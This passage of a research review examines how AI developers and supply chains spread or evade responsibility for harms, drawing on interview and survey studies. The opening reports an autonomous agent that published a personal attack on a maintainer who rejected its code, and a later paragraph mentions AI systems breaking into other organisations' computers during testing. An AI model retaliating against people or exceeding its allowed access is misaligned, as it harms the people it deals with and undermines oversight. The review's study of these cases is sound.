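The main case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Its supply chain has five layers: the framework's developers, the language model providers, the plugin writers, the platforms and the person who runs the agent. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability for the whole chain. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

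Nguyen and colleagues looked for 20 conditions that undermine accountability and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. The result is weak evidence about ordinary products, because they deliberately chose the most autonomous agent with a public record. Their analysis supports only a narrower version of their claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". A firm where everyone says someone else is responsible can fix this by naming who is, and new rules or incentives could close many of the gaps in accountability between firms. The only thing reform can't do is make the software itself answer for a harm, because software can't experience punishment or remorse. Most of the gaps described by the engineers in Widder and Nafus's study are of the kinds that people could close.

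### How other industries divide the duties

Any complex industry would probably produce some of these attitudes. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked for twenty years at a multinational technology company before the current AI boom. Her *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (2000) describes how developers handed a product to the sales staff, who handed it to outside integrators, and so on down to the user. "No one of us is responsible for the outcomes of our collective labor," she wrote, though she did not accept this as an excuse. Widder draws a similar comparison with Nike, which at first disowned the sweatshop conditions in its subcontractors' factories. Widder and Nafus interviewed nobody who built cars or bridges, so their study cannot show that AI engineers pass on responsibility more readily than others.

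The technology itself may still make AI a harder case than other industries. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity that helps other industries isolate a fault. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's complaint about modularity, because engineers behave as if the parts were separate even though errors pass between them.

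Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one company sells hospitals a model that turns doctors' speech into text. An update improves the model's overall accuracy but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken with certain accents. The wrong words enter patients' records. A second company's model uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and begins to miss at-risk patients. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model. The speech company sees only that its average score went up. The sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists, so it could spend months searching its own model for an error that came from the speech model.

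Failures in ordinary software can also spread from one company to another. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stranded millions of travellers. The airline Delta knew it could sue CrowdStrike, but the sepsis company may not know whom to sue.

Older industries also divide work finely, but they have had longer to assign duties to particular positions. In the hospital case, the sepsis company could lose its American medical clearance even though another firm caused the fault. That risk gives the company a strong reason to find out what goes into its model, though it may seem unfair. Hopkins and colleagues also point to finance, where rules determine who must disclose what, and to mobile phones, where competing firms adopted shared standards for exchanging data. According to Widder and Nafus, buyers of physical goods routinely question suppliers about things like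 wages.

Such rules have begun to appear for AI. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a case in which a company was liable for what its website's chatbot wrote, and notes that the EU's AI Act places duties further upstream, on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

Putting the whole chain inside one firm would not solve the problem either. Hopkins and colleagues expect such a firm to find and repair faults more easily, because it can see every component. They also expect it to have little incentive to admit a fault or compensate a hospital, because the hospital would find it expensive to switch to a competitor.

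### Located accountability and three remedies

Suchman proposed "located accountability" for people who control only a small part of a system. They should answer for technology from their particular place in a network of working relations, which means learning whom their work depends on and affects, and taking responsibility for their part in those relationships. They don't have to foresee every outcome, but they should act on what they can see. Suchman offered this as an alternative to two approaches she criticised. In "design from nowhere", designers deliver solutions to users they have never met and lose sight of their own position. In "detached intimacy", they become so absorbed in their company and profession that they answer only to their employer.

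In one of Suchman's own projects, being accountable in her sense meant juggling obligations to the management and staff of a large law firm, whose interests conflicted. Lawyers there described the staff who catalogued documents as doing mindless work, but Suchman's team watched the staff and found that the job took considerable judgment. Then the firm's technology director told the researchers, in confidence, that management might send the work to the Philippines. The researchers kept the secret, but they checked their report with the staff's supervisor and wrote it to show management what the firm would lose. The staff still had their jobs when the project ended, partly because they had reduced the cost of their own work, and Suchman claimed only a modest influence.

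Widder and Nafus apply the idea to AI in three proposals, each asking for a larger change than the last.

The least disruptive option keeps the work modular but assigns duties more clearly. Each company would add what it knows to a model card that is passed along with the model, and a manager would decide which questions belong to engineers, salespeople or lawyers. This suits existing habits, but it misses harms that nobody has been assigned to address and gives the people affected no say.

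The second approach would strengthen the connections between companies. Buyers would ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and how much the workers who labelled it earned, and contracts could require answers. Developers would hear about accidents elsewhere and add obstacles to misuse, as the face-detection team did. This seems the most promising of the three approaches for most firms because it builds on the customer ties that participants already valued, though it depends on customers caring enough to ask.

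The most radical proposal is to abandon modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus give the example of a patient intake form that the anthropologist Mary Gray and her colleagues developed with community health workers in North Carolina, through 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of biweekly ones. A team that works this closely with users should notice problems that outsiders miss. But it would still need general tools such as compilers, which nobody can design separately for every clinic.

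Under the first proposal, the translation engineer might record that he had not tested his demonstration for bias. Under the second, the client's contract could require a test before anyone relied on the translations, with the engineer available to explain his components. Under the third, he would design the system with the interpreters and patients who needed it.

Widder and Nafus did not test any of these remedies, and a badly designed one could become another way to pass responsibility along. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) offers application developers a method for checking their products' safety. It acknowledges that the method could shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that build the underlying models, even though its checks are meant to supplement those companies' own.

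## How developers explain why a harm is or is not theirs to answer for

Modular work lets engineers attribute responsibility to others, but engineers also have views about where responsibility ought to lie. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia about those views. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private firms, on systems that ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis asked about each person's work and routine, then how fairness and ethics came into it, then about ethical problems in AI generally. They deliberately left ethics undefined to learn what the practitioners took it to mean.

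All 21 participants considered ethics a critical part of their work, and they knew about notorious failures such as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car. They were much less clear about who should be held responsible for such failures.

### Law, employers, clients, users and machines

Many practitioners started with the law. One in the public sector said that an organisation using data first asks whether the use is legal, while ethics is "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another said that a law lets a chief executive adopt a moral position without having to defend it to shareholders.

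Where the law was vague, practitioners relied on their employers. One called their company "highly, highly ethical" but couldn't remember what the acronyms in its motto stood for. An academic who worked on autonomous weapons had more guidance to draw on, citing just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when killing in war is permissible.

Practitioners also held clients responsible, a group Orr and Davis define as anyone who commissions the work without doing the technical part, including senior executives and research funders. "Ultimately, it's up to the client," one practitioner said. Another complained that executives tell data scientists to maximise profit or clicks without giving them moral guidance, so a company ends up advertising on a neo-Nazi site that nobody there wanted to support.

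Practitioners kept the technical decisions for themselves. One said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". But how a system is built can affect who gets hurt. One practitioner admitted that designers often make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding the consequences for other people. Another said that accountability never came up with clients, because clients didn't know enough about the algorithms to raise it. Clients can't settle ethical questions they don't know exist, which undermines the appeal to their authority.

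Practitioners assigned part of the responsibility for a released system to users and to the machine itself. One compared his former employer to a gun maker, who doesn't fire the gun. Another imagined an AI system causing a patient's death and said the developers could defend themselves if they had analysed its safety carefully and missed the fault only because the system was so complicated. This standard for blame is reasonable, and it is demanding because it protects only developers who looked for the fault.

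Orr and Davis combined remarks from different people in this account, so perhaps no single practitioner passed responsibility in every direction it describes. All 21 practitioners had also agreed to talk about a sensitive subject.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

An engineer who says "it's up to the client" may be describing the job accurately or may be avoiding guilt. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. They can avoid that guilt if they stop applying the standards to what they do. Bandura called this "moral disengagement" and described eight ways people do it.

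Suppose an engineer has built a model that misses some seriously ill patients. Moral justification means presenting the harm as serving a worthy purpose, so the engineer might say the model will save lives in the long run. Euphemistic labelling means giving the harm a mild name, such as calling the missed patients "edge cases". Advantageous comparison means comparing the harm with something worse, perhaps the number of patients that tired doctors miss.

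Displacement of responsibility means attributing the decision to an authority, such as the manager who chose the release date. Diffusion of responsibility means spreading it across a group, so that each person on a team of forty feels almost none of it. People can also disregard or distort the consequences, for example by never asking what happened to the patients the model missed. Dehumanisation means seeing the victims as less than full people, perhaps as rows in a dataset. Attribution of blame means deciding that the victims brought the harm on themselves, such as by going to the doctor too late.

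Any of these excuses might be true. If tired doctors miss more patients than the model does, that is a good reason to use the model. A remark that fits Bandura's list is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has morally disengaged.

### Forty developers of health-care tools

American regulators had proposed giving developers of medical machine learning more responsibility for finding and reducing harm. The proposal would work only if developers accepted this responsibility, so Nichol, Halley and colleagues (*Not in my AI*, 2022) looked for signs of acceptance in interviews with 40 people who built predictive tools for health care in the United States. Most worked for software companies, and the rest for hospitals and insurers. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so participants who discussed it raised it themselves.

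Many developers recognised that such tools could do harm, for example through bias or wrong predictions. Some then played down the harm or their own part in it, in eight ways. These are not Bandura's eight, and Nichol and colleagues do not match the two lists, but most of their types have a fairly close counterpart:

| Type of statement | What one developer said | Nearest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
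| No different elsewhere | Stolen financial data can ruin a life more than most leaked diagnoses | Advantageous comparison |
| The status quo is worse | A person deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer | Advantageous comparison |
| Benefits justify the risks | Machine learning has hurt minorities but has much to offer medicine | Moral justification |
| Not in my AI | Bias may matter more for medical devices than for decision support | Distortion of consequences |
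| The model doesn't decide | The clinician chooses whether to treat | Displacement of responsibility |
| Off-label use | It depends on the users' motives | No close match |
| Not my job | The speaker is not a health economist | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Regulation prevents harm | Federal law already forbids it | Displacement of responsibility |

None of the eight types involves contempt for patients or blames them for their injuries. Several are factual claims that someone could check. For example, a hospital could count how often its clinicians overrule a model. If they almost never do, "the clinician decides" is a poor defence.

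Other developers accepted some responsibility. One said that if the tool wrongly flagged a patient for a gruelling treatment, the blame "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Another had joined discussions with a separate modelling team and steered it away from predicting costs, because costs are easy to measure but predicting them can lead to harmful decisions.

A third developer described an algorithm that decides whether to pay insurance claims. Suppose it handles 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid. At a strict setting, it pays 840 valid claims and 10 invalid ones, so its precision (the share of paid claims that are valid) is 98.8% and its recall (the share of valid claims that it pays) is 93.3%. At a lenient setting, it pays 890 valid claims and 60 invalid ones, so precision falls to 93.7% and recall rises to 98.9%. Both settings make 70 mistakes, so their overall accuracy is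 the same, but the strict setting wrongly refuses 60 people and the lenient one only 10. The developer preferred to see claims paid, and said that data scientists have "tremendous powers" here because the people they work for don't understand these measures.

Nichol and colleagues do not know what separated the engaged developers from the disengaged ones, but suggest investigating education, experience of health care, position in the company and demographic differences. They report almost no overlap between the two groups, but their quotations show a less clear division. They also quote the developer who relied on federal law as an example of engagement, because that person would not have stayed in the job without believing that the products helped patients. The developer who compared health data with financial data also worried about misuse, but was resigned to it: "a company's gonna do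 what a company's gonna do."

Few of the engaged developers described doing anything to prevent harm. Nichol and colleagues say they make no claim about any interviewee's psychological process.

### Counting only physical harm

Developers can avoid the question of responsibility if they define harm narrowly enough. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) draws on interviews with eight people from three Finnish health-care projects, all of which were building prototypes. The developers treated only physical harm as relevant and thought their systems couldn't cause any. One developer, who worked on a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, accepted that it might misdirect a region's funds or lead a school to take useless action, "but no one is going to die because of it".

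Another team was building a speech test that could affect the diagnosis of memory illnesses, and people could take it without supervision. The developers thought it enough to stress that the system did not make a formal diagnosis. Stressing this may protect the company, but a bad result could still frighten someone, and a good result could lead someone to put off seeing a doctor.

These developers felt accountable for keeping sensitive data secure and for errors in their code, and they had established methods for handling both. They could also imagine social harms when interviewers asked, but had no method for dealing with them.

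In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, the companion study that found the same narrow idea of harm, all six respondents said that considering ethics was useful but was not part of their development practices. They expected users to judge the system's suggestions critically, which is hard to reconcile with their view that users would gain nothing from technical details. The one respondent who worked on medical AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, which suggests that physical danger makes developers feel more personally responsible.

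Both studies had too few respondents to show how common these views were, even in 2019. Practitioners have since become more aware of other harms.

### Privacy and the 37%

Privacy is a useful test because engineers can protect it directly, for example by collecting less data. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) draws on interviews with six senior engineers. It also uses a survey of 124 systems engineers reported earlier in *Inside the Organization* (Spiekermann, Korunovska and Langheinrich, 2018). The survey went to the mailing list of a conference on new computing technologies, so it covers engineers who build new systems rather than machine learning engineers in particular.

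In the survey, 63% of respondents felt responsible for building in privacy. Bednar and colleagues describe the other 37% as dismissing their responsibility, which is probably too strong. Respondents said how far they agreed that privacy was not their responsibility, and the 37% includes everyone who did not clearly disagree, some of whom may have been undecided.

Two of the six engineers interviewed said they felt responsible, but both denied it at other points in the same conversation. One argued that if he did not develop the system, "somebody else will", a reason people at frontier labs also give. In an earlier study from 2003 that Bednar and colleagues describe, engineers gave answers that together excused them from dealing with privacy at any stage. They said it was "not yet necessary" while they were building prototypes, or "not necessary anymore" because security tools would take care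 of it.

Two-thirds of the surveyed engineers said they had the skill to build in privacy, but 52% said they lacked the autonomy to do it. Managers felt more responsible than other engineers did. Some of the 37% may therefore have been right that the decision belonged to somebody else.

### Telling programmers what their job is

How engineers see their role may also depend on what others say about it. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, tested this in an online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. Each programmer read one of two short texts, chosen at random, describing a supposed consensus among leading experts. In one text, the experts held that a programmer's role is mainly technical and that bias is a job for specialist teams, companies and governments. In the other, they held that the role is both technical and ethical, and that programmers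 share responsibility for bias.

The programmers then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups". Those who had read that the role was partly ethical averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the others.

Nearly all of this difference came from people who were more accepting of inequality between social groups. Román Almánzar and colleagues measured this with four statements, including "It is unjust to try to make groups equal," and divided the programmers at the median:

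| Acceptance of group inequality | Read that the role is technical | Read that the role is also ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| Upper half | 3.71 | 5.02 |

The more egalitarian programmers intended to correct bias whatever they had read. Among the less egalitarian, being told that bias was somebody else's job made a large difference to that intention. The dividing line was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant less support for equality, so the upper half included people who mildly favoured equality.

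Román Almánzar and colleagues conclude that the first text lowered intentions and the second raised them. But nobody in the experiment read a neutral text, so one text alone could have produced the whole difference. The texts also differed in several ways at once. For example, the first said that autonomous systems will eventually bear moral responsibility themselves, and the second denied this. Agreeing to correct bias a few minutes after reading that experts expect it is also much easier than delaying a release to correct it.

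Still, this is one of the few studies here that can show cause and effect. It suggests that hearing the job described as "merely technical" can influence people, though it can't show whether that description is right.

### What AI researchers worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The studies above all asked about harms that their researchers had chosen or that came up in conversation. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. In the summer of 2024, they had invited almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers; 7.6% started the survey and about 5% finished it.

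In the answers reported in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, no single worry dominated. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, appeared in 3.4%. A further 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, or keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction, so the 3.4% leaves out some related fears.

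Only 3.0% raised the concern that developers or users were failing to take responsibility or were shifting it elsewhere. The question asked about their greatest worry, so this figure does not measure how many AI researchers feel responsible for harm. A researcher who worries most about criminals using AI may also feel bound to make that harder. In their answers, researchers more often located the danger in how people use AI than in how its makers behave. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, adds that few of those worried about misuse named a particular use, which leaves it unclear whom they would hold responsible.

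Almost all respondents also agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that AI researchers and the public differ on whose job it is to make sure people use AI safely. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about frontier labs.

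### The case for a limited role

Many of the reasons developers give add up to a serious argument for a limited role, starting with who has the right to decide. An insurer has to decide how many valid claims it may reject in order to catch invalid ones. That is a question about how to treat people, and knowing how to train a model gives nobody a special right to answer it. The developer who preferred to see claims paid was generous to patients, but a colleague with other sympathies could just as quietly choose the strict setting. If engineers act on their own values, policy will depend on who happens to be on the team. No voter chose these engineers, and patients may never learn that engineers made a choice.

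Engineers also often know less than their clients about how people will use a system. A hospital, for example, knows its patients, its staff and what happens on a busy night. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* criticises developers' narrow view of harm, but says it is unreasonable to expect them to analyse a system's social effects without training or help. It suggests dividing the work or hiring specialists.

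The argument for deferring to the law is even stronger. Legislators can hear from the people affected and can be voted out. A law also binds competitors, so a company doesn't lose business to them by being careful. The medical developer in the same study said that strict regulation already settled many ethical questions, and admitted that the team thought about them less as a result.

The public seems to share some of this view. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Fifty-six per cent chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. Respondents could name only one party, so many who chose the company may still think the engineers deserve some blame.

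The argument from democracy supports deferring to clients less than it supports deferring to legislators, because nobody elected the insurer's executives either. Their legal authority to run the company justifies deferring to them only within limits that the public has some say in. *Visions, values, voices* also reports that AI researchers want the public involved downstream rather than upstream. Researchers who think this can't easily claim to leave the important choices to society.

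An engineer needs a mandate to decide for other people, but not to inform them. The developer of the claims algorithm could show the insurer's managers both settings, explain that one wrongly refuses 60 people and the other 10, and ask them to choose. If the managers don't understand precision and recall, explaining the difference is part of the technical job, because nobody else at the meeting can do it. Once they understand the choice and a regulator can examine it, the developer has good reason to accept a lawful decision he or she dislikes. A developer who doesn't explain the choice has made it alone, regardless of the job description.

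Deferring to the law works when a rule covers the harm and the engineer knows what the rule requires. Some of Bednar and colleagues' interviewees wanted to wait for lawyers to settle the legal position on privacy, although European data protection law was already more than twenty years old. When no rule exists, "it's legal" may mean only that legislators haven't considered the matter, and engineers may be the first to notice the gap.

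Whether it is reasonable to leave responsibility to users depends on whether they can judge the system's output or refuse it. A radiologist with time to study the scan can do both. A person taking an automated memory test alone at home can do little to check the result, and a job applicant may not know that an algorithm rejected the application.

An engineer with a limited role is also responsible for the quality of the technical work, including tests that would reveal a foreseeable harm. Some work is wrong to take part in even in a limited role. The practitioner who told Orr and Davis that decisions were up to the client also said that the firm would do nothing illegal on a client's behalf. The same reasoning applies to a grave danger that no law yet covers. If an engineer has reported the danger to the person in charge and been ignored, the fact that the decision was someone else's no longer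 justifies continuing to build the system.

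## What engineers do when they have concerns but little power

An engineer who warns the person in charge and gets no answer can drop the matter, work around the manager or leave. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what they had done in that position. They surveyed people on whether they had "ever had ethical concerns" about a system they had to work on, and let respondents decide what counted as ethical. Between May and August 2022, 115 people responded, and 21 of them also gave interviews. They had been coding for 17 years on average. The study covers software in general, though most of the interviewees built "smart" machines of some kind. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time.

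The respondents chose to take part, so the study can't show how many engineers have such concerns. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), a post on the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow, Widder invited readers to take the survey and urged them to "vote with our feet", since engineers could easily find other jobs. People who answered that invitation probably took ethics seriously already. The study can still refute the sweeping claim that engineers don't care, and show what happens to some of those who do.

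### From a wrong number to a whole business

Seventeen respondents worried about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about the surveillance of workers or citizens. The topic turned out to matter less than how much of the employer's plans a concern called into question:

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A data error in simulations of construction cranes | The company investigated and found the error |
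| A feature | Rounding map coordinates, which would deny some people insurance | The client refused a fix and the engineer quit |
| A product | Telecom software that an engineer suspected of serving government surveillance | He did as little work on it as he could |
| The company's purpose | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The crane and insurance examples come from the same engineer. He reported a problem both times, but the people paying for the work wanted it fixed only in the crane case. After a run of crane accidents, everyone wanted the simulations to be right, and the company welcomed his warning. In the insurance case, the engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood himself, proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking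 out of turn and threatened to fire him.

### Fixes, refusals and resignations

Engineers often began with a technical fix. One engineer's boss wanted an app to show workers' locations at all times, although most of them would install it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever someone left the site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

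Others appealed to concerns their managers already had. A machine learning researcher feared that his project on face identification would end up serving surveillance. He persuaded his managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He raised his ethical worries, but also told them that the team was too understaffed for the harder task of identification. This got a better result than many open objections did, but because the decision rested partly on a staff shortage, the company might reverse it if it hired more people.

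Open refusal sometimes worked too. An engineer on hospital software told his manager that he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and that the manager could write him up or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. Some engineers asked for a different project, which is easier for senior staff and at firms with plenty of other work. One company's policy let anyone decline military projects.

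Quitting or refusing work had mixed results. The engineer with the tracking app left, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. But a contractor who turned down work learned that the company had hired someone else. He thought he might have done more good by accepting the contract and doing it badly. Widder and colleagues also cite the chief executive of the data company Palantir, who said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for American immigration authorities, though the contract continued.

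An engineer who is free to leave can therefore still be unable to stop anything. The man at the payday lender expected that if he told the founders to shut down or lose him, they would reply, "Alright, leave, I guess."

### Money, visas and friendly bosses

Many respondents didn't even feel free to leave their jobs. Asked what had made it harder to act, one wrote only "Money." Others mentioned families to support or high prices, while those who had acted often credited savings or a lack of dependents. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to a job, have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country, so they "end up taking whatever is available."

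People also feared for their reputations. After one interviewee raised concerns about a job-matching app for an aid organisation, the director said he couldn't fire someone under contract, but warned that the aid sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was more or less over. News from larger companies can cause the same fear. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. One of Widder and Nafus's participants, who remembered the case only vaguely, took it to mean that Google cared about ethics "to a certain point."

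Both hostile and pleasant workplaces discouraged objections. Some respondents found it harder to speak up because their boss was friendly. The face-identification researcher said working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Raising a concern could also be miserable. The insurance engineer, who had left several jobs over ethics, once vomited in the car park before going in to work. Afterwards he tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that it would be easier to "cut and run". A colleague who met him then could easily have thought he didn't care.

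### The garment workers

One of Widder and Nafus's participants helped to stop a project without refusing it. Her team often used computer vision to automate quality control, and a potential client asked for what it called "object tracking". She went through the training videos and saw garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night. The software would infer what they were doing from their movements. She realised that when people were resting, "You're just telling the system that this person's not doing anything."

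Nobody on the team wanted to do the work, so they kept putting other projects first until the client withdrew. "Thankfully it didn't go anywhere," one interviewee said. Widder and Nafus compare this to "weapons of the weak", the political scientist James Scott's phrase for the foot-dragging and feigned ignorance that peasants use to resist landlords they are afraid to defy. They find it striking that well-resourced AI developers need such methods.

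The method depended on a lot of luck. Widder and Nafus suspect she may have been the only person to look at the videos, and someone who saw only the label "object tracking" would have had no reason to delay. Her colleagues shared her reluctance, and the team had enough control over its schedule to let a paying customer wait.

Even then, the success was limited. The client could take the same videos to another supplier. The team's employer never had to decide whether it would monitor workers, so someone would have to raise the objection again at the next such request, and perhaps nobody would. The garment workers had no say. Because the team gave no reasons for the delay, nobody could challenge them. Engineers could stall a dull but necessary safety test in the same way, and outsiders couldn't tell the two delays apart.

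Quiet resistance can also be dangerous when the product ships anyway. One respondent to the 2022 survey deliberately wrote a poor program for getting around spam filters, which probably spared people some spam. A deliberately poor update to hospital software could kill someone, so the engineer who openly refused chose the better course.

It is also unclear how little power the garment-worker team had. There is no threat in the account, and no attempt to object openly. A plain refusal might have failed, or the team may just have found it more comfortable to let the project lapse than to argue.

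### Losing to other priorities

The insurance engineer faced a client and a manager, but engineers more often run up against a budget or a timetable. Deng and colleagues, who found responsible AI losing out to other work in more than 120 of their 161 studies, also describe how. Managers assign engineers to the main model first and leave few to test fairness. People who check for bias usually have to fit into the product team's schedule, which may allow only a superficial look. Leaders push back if the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have the most difficulty, because many are struggling to survive and lack the dedicated teams of larger firms.

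In several studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with better resources. Some who stayed in it feared that their assessments were turning into box-ticking. Practitioners had more success when they could point to a regulation or a customer asking for the work, since managers already had reasons to care about both.

The figure of 120 is a count of studies, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI. Deng and colleagues also found more than 120 studies in which even people assigned to responsible AI lacked the knowledge or training to do it well. At least 81 of the 161 studies must therefore report both problems. More time alone would not help a data scientist who misreads fairness test results.

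Repeatedly losing these arguments wears people down. Several AI practitioners interviewed by Micarah Malone-Gawu for her dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, described what she calls ethical fatigue. An AI architect said that people get "tired of bringing up fairness" when every meeting ends with performance targets and deadlines. Another participant spoke of becoming "the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." Malone-Gawu argues that repeated conflict between principles and targets leads people to disengage, become resigned or rationalise.

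This was a side finding in a small study, which variously gives the number of participants as nine, ten or eleven. The study is far too small to establish her further claim that women and racial minorities carry more of the strain. But the finding fits what the insurance engineer said about his own growing detachment, and suggests that powerlessness may cause some indifference. Researchers would have to follow people over time to find out. For her doctoral thesis, Sonja Rattay did longer fieldwork with a team that was adding ethics toolkits to its technical routine. She describes the effect on developers as "moral stress", a concept she takes partly from nursing research.

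### When everyone wants to help

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, published in November 2026, Thao Do-Ngoc and Emma Carmel came close to testing whether profit is the only obstacle to people acting on their concerns. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Some worked for companies, others in law enforcement, research or support for survivors. Their whole purpose was to prevent abuse, so they should have found it easier to act if profit were the only obstacle. Do-Ngoc and Carmel treat responsible AI as a series of everyday judgements. Someone has to notice a problem, decide how much it matters, find a way to act, and get the result built into a system that people go on using.

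A concern can fail at any of these points. One participant linked visa, travel and financial records to find hidden victims. Asked whether this might lead to racial profiling, the participant replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry." Frontline staff wanted a screening tool for workers to include photographs so that they could tell apart people with similar names, but the developers left them out after deciding that the pictures could put workers in danger. Another participant's team assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so its chatbot required no account and had a button for leaving quickly. But a colleague in the field who designed a model that accounted for men's vulnerability found that it was little used.

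Do-Ngoc and Carmel also distinguish two kinds of inaction. In "constrained action", a person has decided what ought to be done but lacks the means to do it. One researcher, building a tool to detect forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship funding the work didn't provide the resources or connections for this, and the researcher lost motivation. In "displaced responsibility", a person sees the issue but assigns responsibility for it to someone else. One technology developer, like the upstream engineers in Widder and Nafus's study, left ethics to the "applicator" of the technology.

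The distinction is useful because someone could check part of the excuse by looking up what the fellowship paid for. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on interviews, so they largely had to take the researcher's word for it.

### No power, or no wish to use it

The survey results in *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) are hard to reconcile with the view that engineers are simply powerless. Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024, 60% of them at large firms. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Respondents were also asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or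 escalate the issue.

Since more than half felt regret and 74% would comply, at least 24% of the sample must have both felt regret and expected to comply, so regret doesn't guarantee refusal. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers may comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do it anyway, but their figures can't separate these motives. Some respondents may also have thought the security feature was justified. The sample was not random, and people don't always do what they predict they will.

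More than half of the social media staff said they would build such a feature "without significant objection". This is harder to explain by lack of power, because an employee who can't stop a project can often still object to it, at less risk than refusing.

High pay can also discourage engineers from acting on their concerns. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew for *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that developers fear they won't find another job, but also that on a seven-figure salary you will "turn your head to a lot of things". A rich engineer has more choices than a visa holder who may have to leave the country, even if those choices would cost a lot of money, but both might say they had none. An interviewee in *It's about power* said that if you have dependents or a medical condition, you can "talk yourself into" thinking there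 is no real choice.

Some engineers may also sincerely underestimate their power. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that the developers had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) described technology workers as scarce and valuable people who therefore "wield power". That may be less true now. *What do software developers think about the automation of their work* (Krzywdzinski, 2026), a large international survey, found that most developers were still cautiously optimistic about their job prospects, but those whose work was already highly automated were much more worried.

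Comparing engineers on the same project would provide better evidence. If fear for their livelihood keeps people quiet, those with savings, secure immigration status and rare skills should object more often than their colleagues. If they don't, fear is a poor explanation. Researchers would need to count objections and resignations separately from cancelled projects, because even a highly skilled engineer can't persuade a company to give up its core business.

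Following the same people as their circumstances change would be better still, since those who care less may have chosen the better-paid jobs. An engineer who gains permanent residence, for example, has much less to lose but the same conscience as before. *It's about power* includes one such case, an interviewee who found it easier to act after money from a father's life insurance made the pay matter less.

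Another test would be to study a company that lets anyone decline military work. If there is no penalty for refusing and hardly anyone refuses, the employees who stay silent probably agree with the work or are indifferent to it. Emails and meeting notes from the time would also help, because people asked years later may remember objecting more firmly than they did. Such records would be of little use for the garment-worker project, where the only trace might be a task that stayed near the bottom of a list.

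Until someone does this research, the best way to judge an engineer's claim of powerlessness is by whether they tried steps less drastic than quitting. The insurance engineer offered the client a fix before he quit, so his claim that he couldn't change the outcome is credible. A developer who would build a surveillance feature without objecting may be just as powerless, but hasn't tested whether objecting would change anything.

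## What happens when ethics becomes a specialist job

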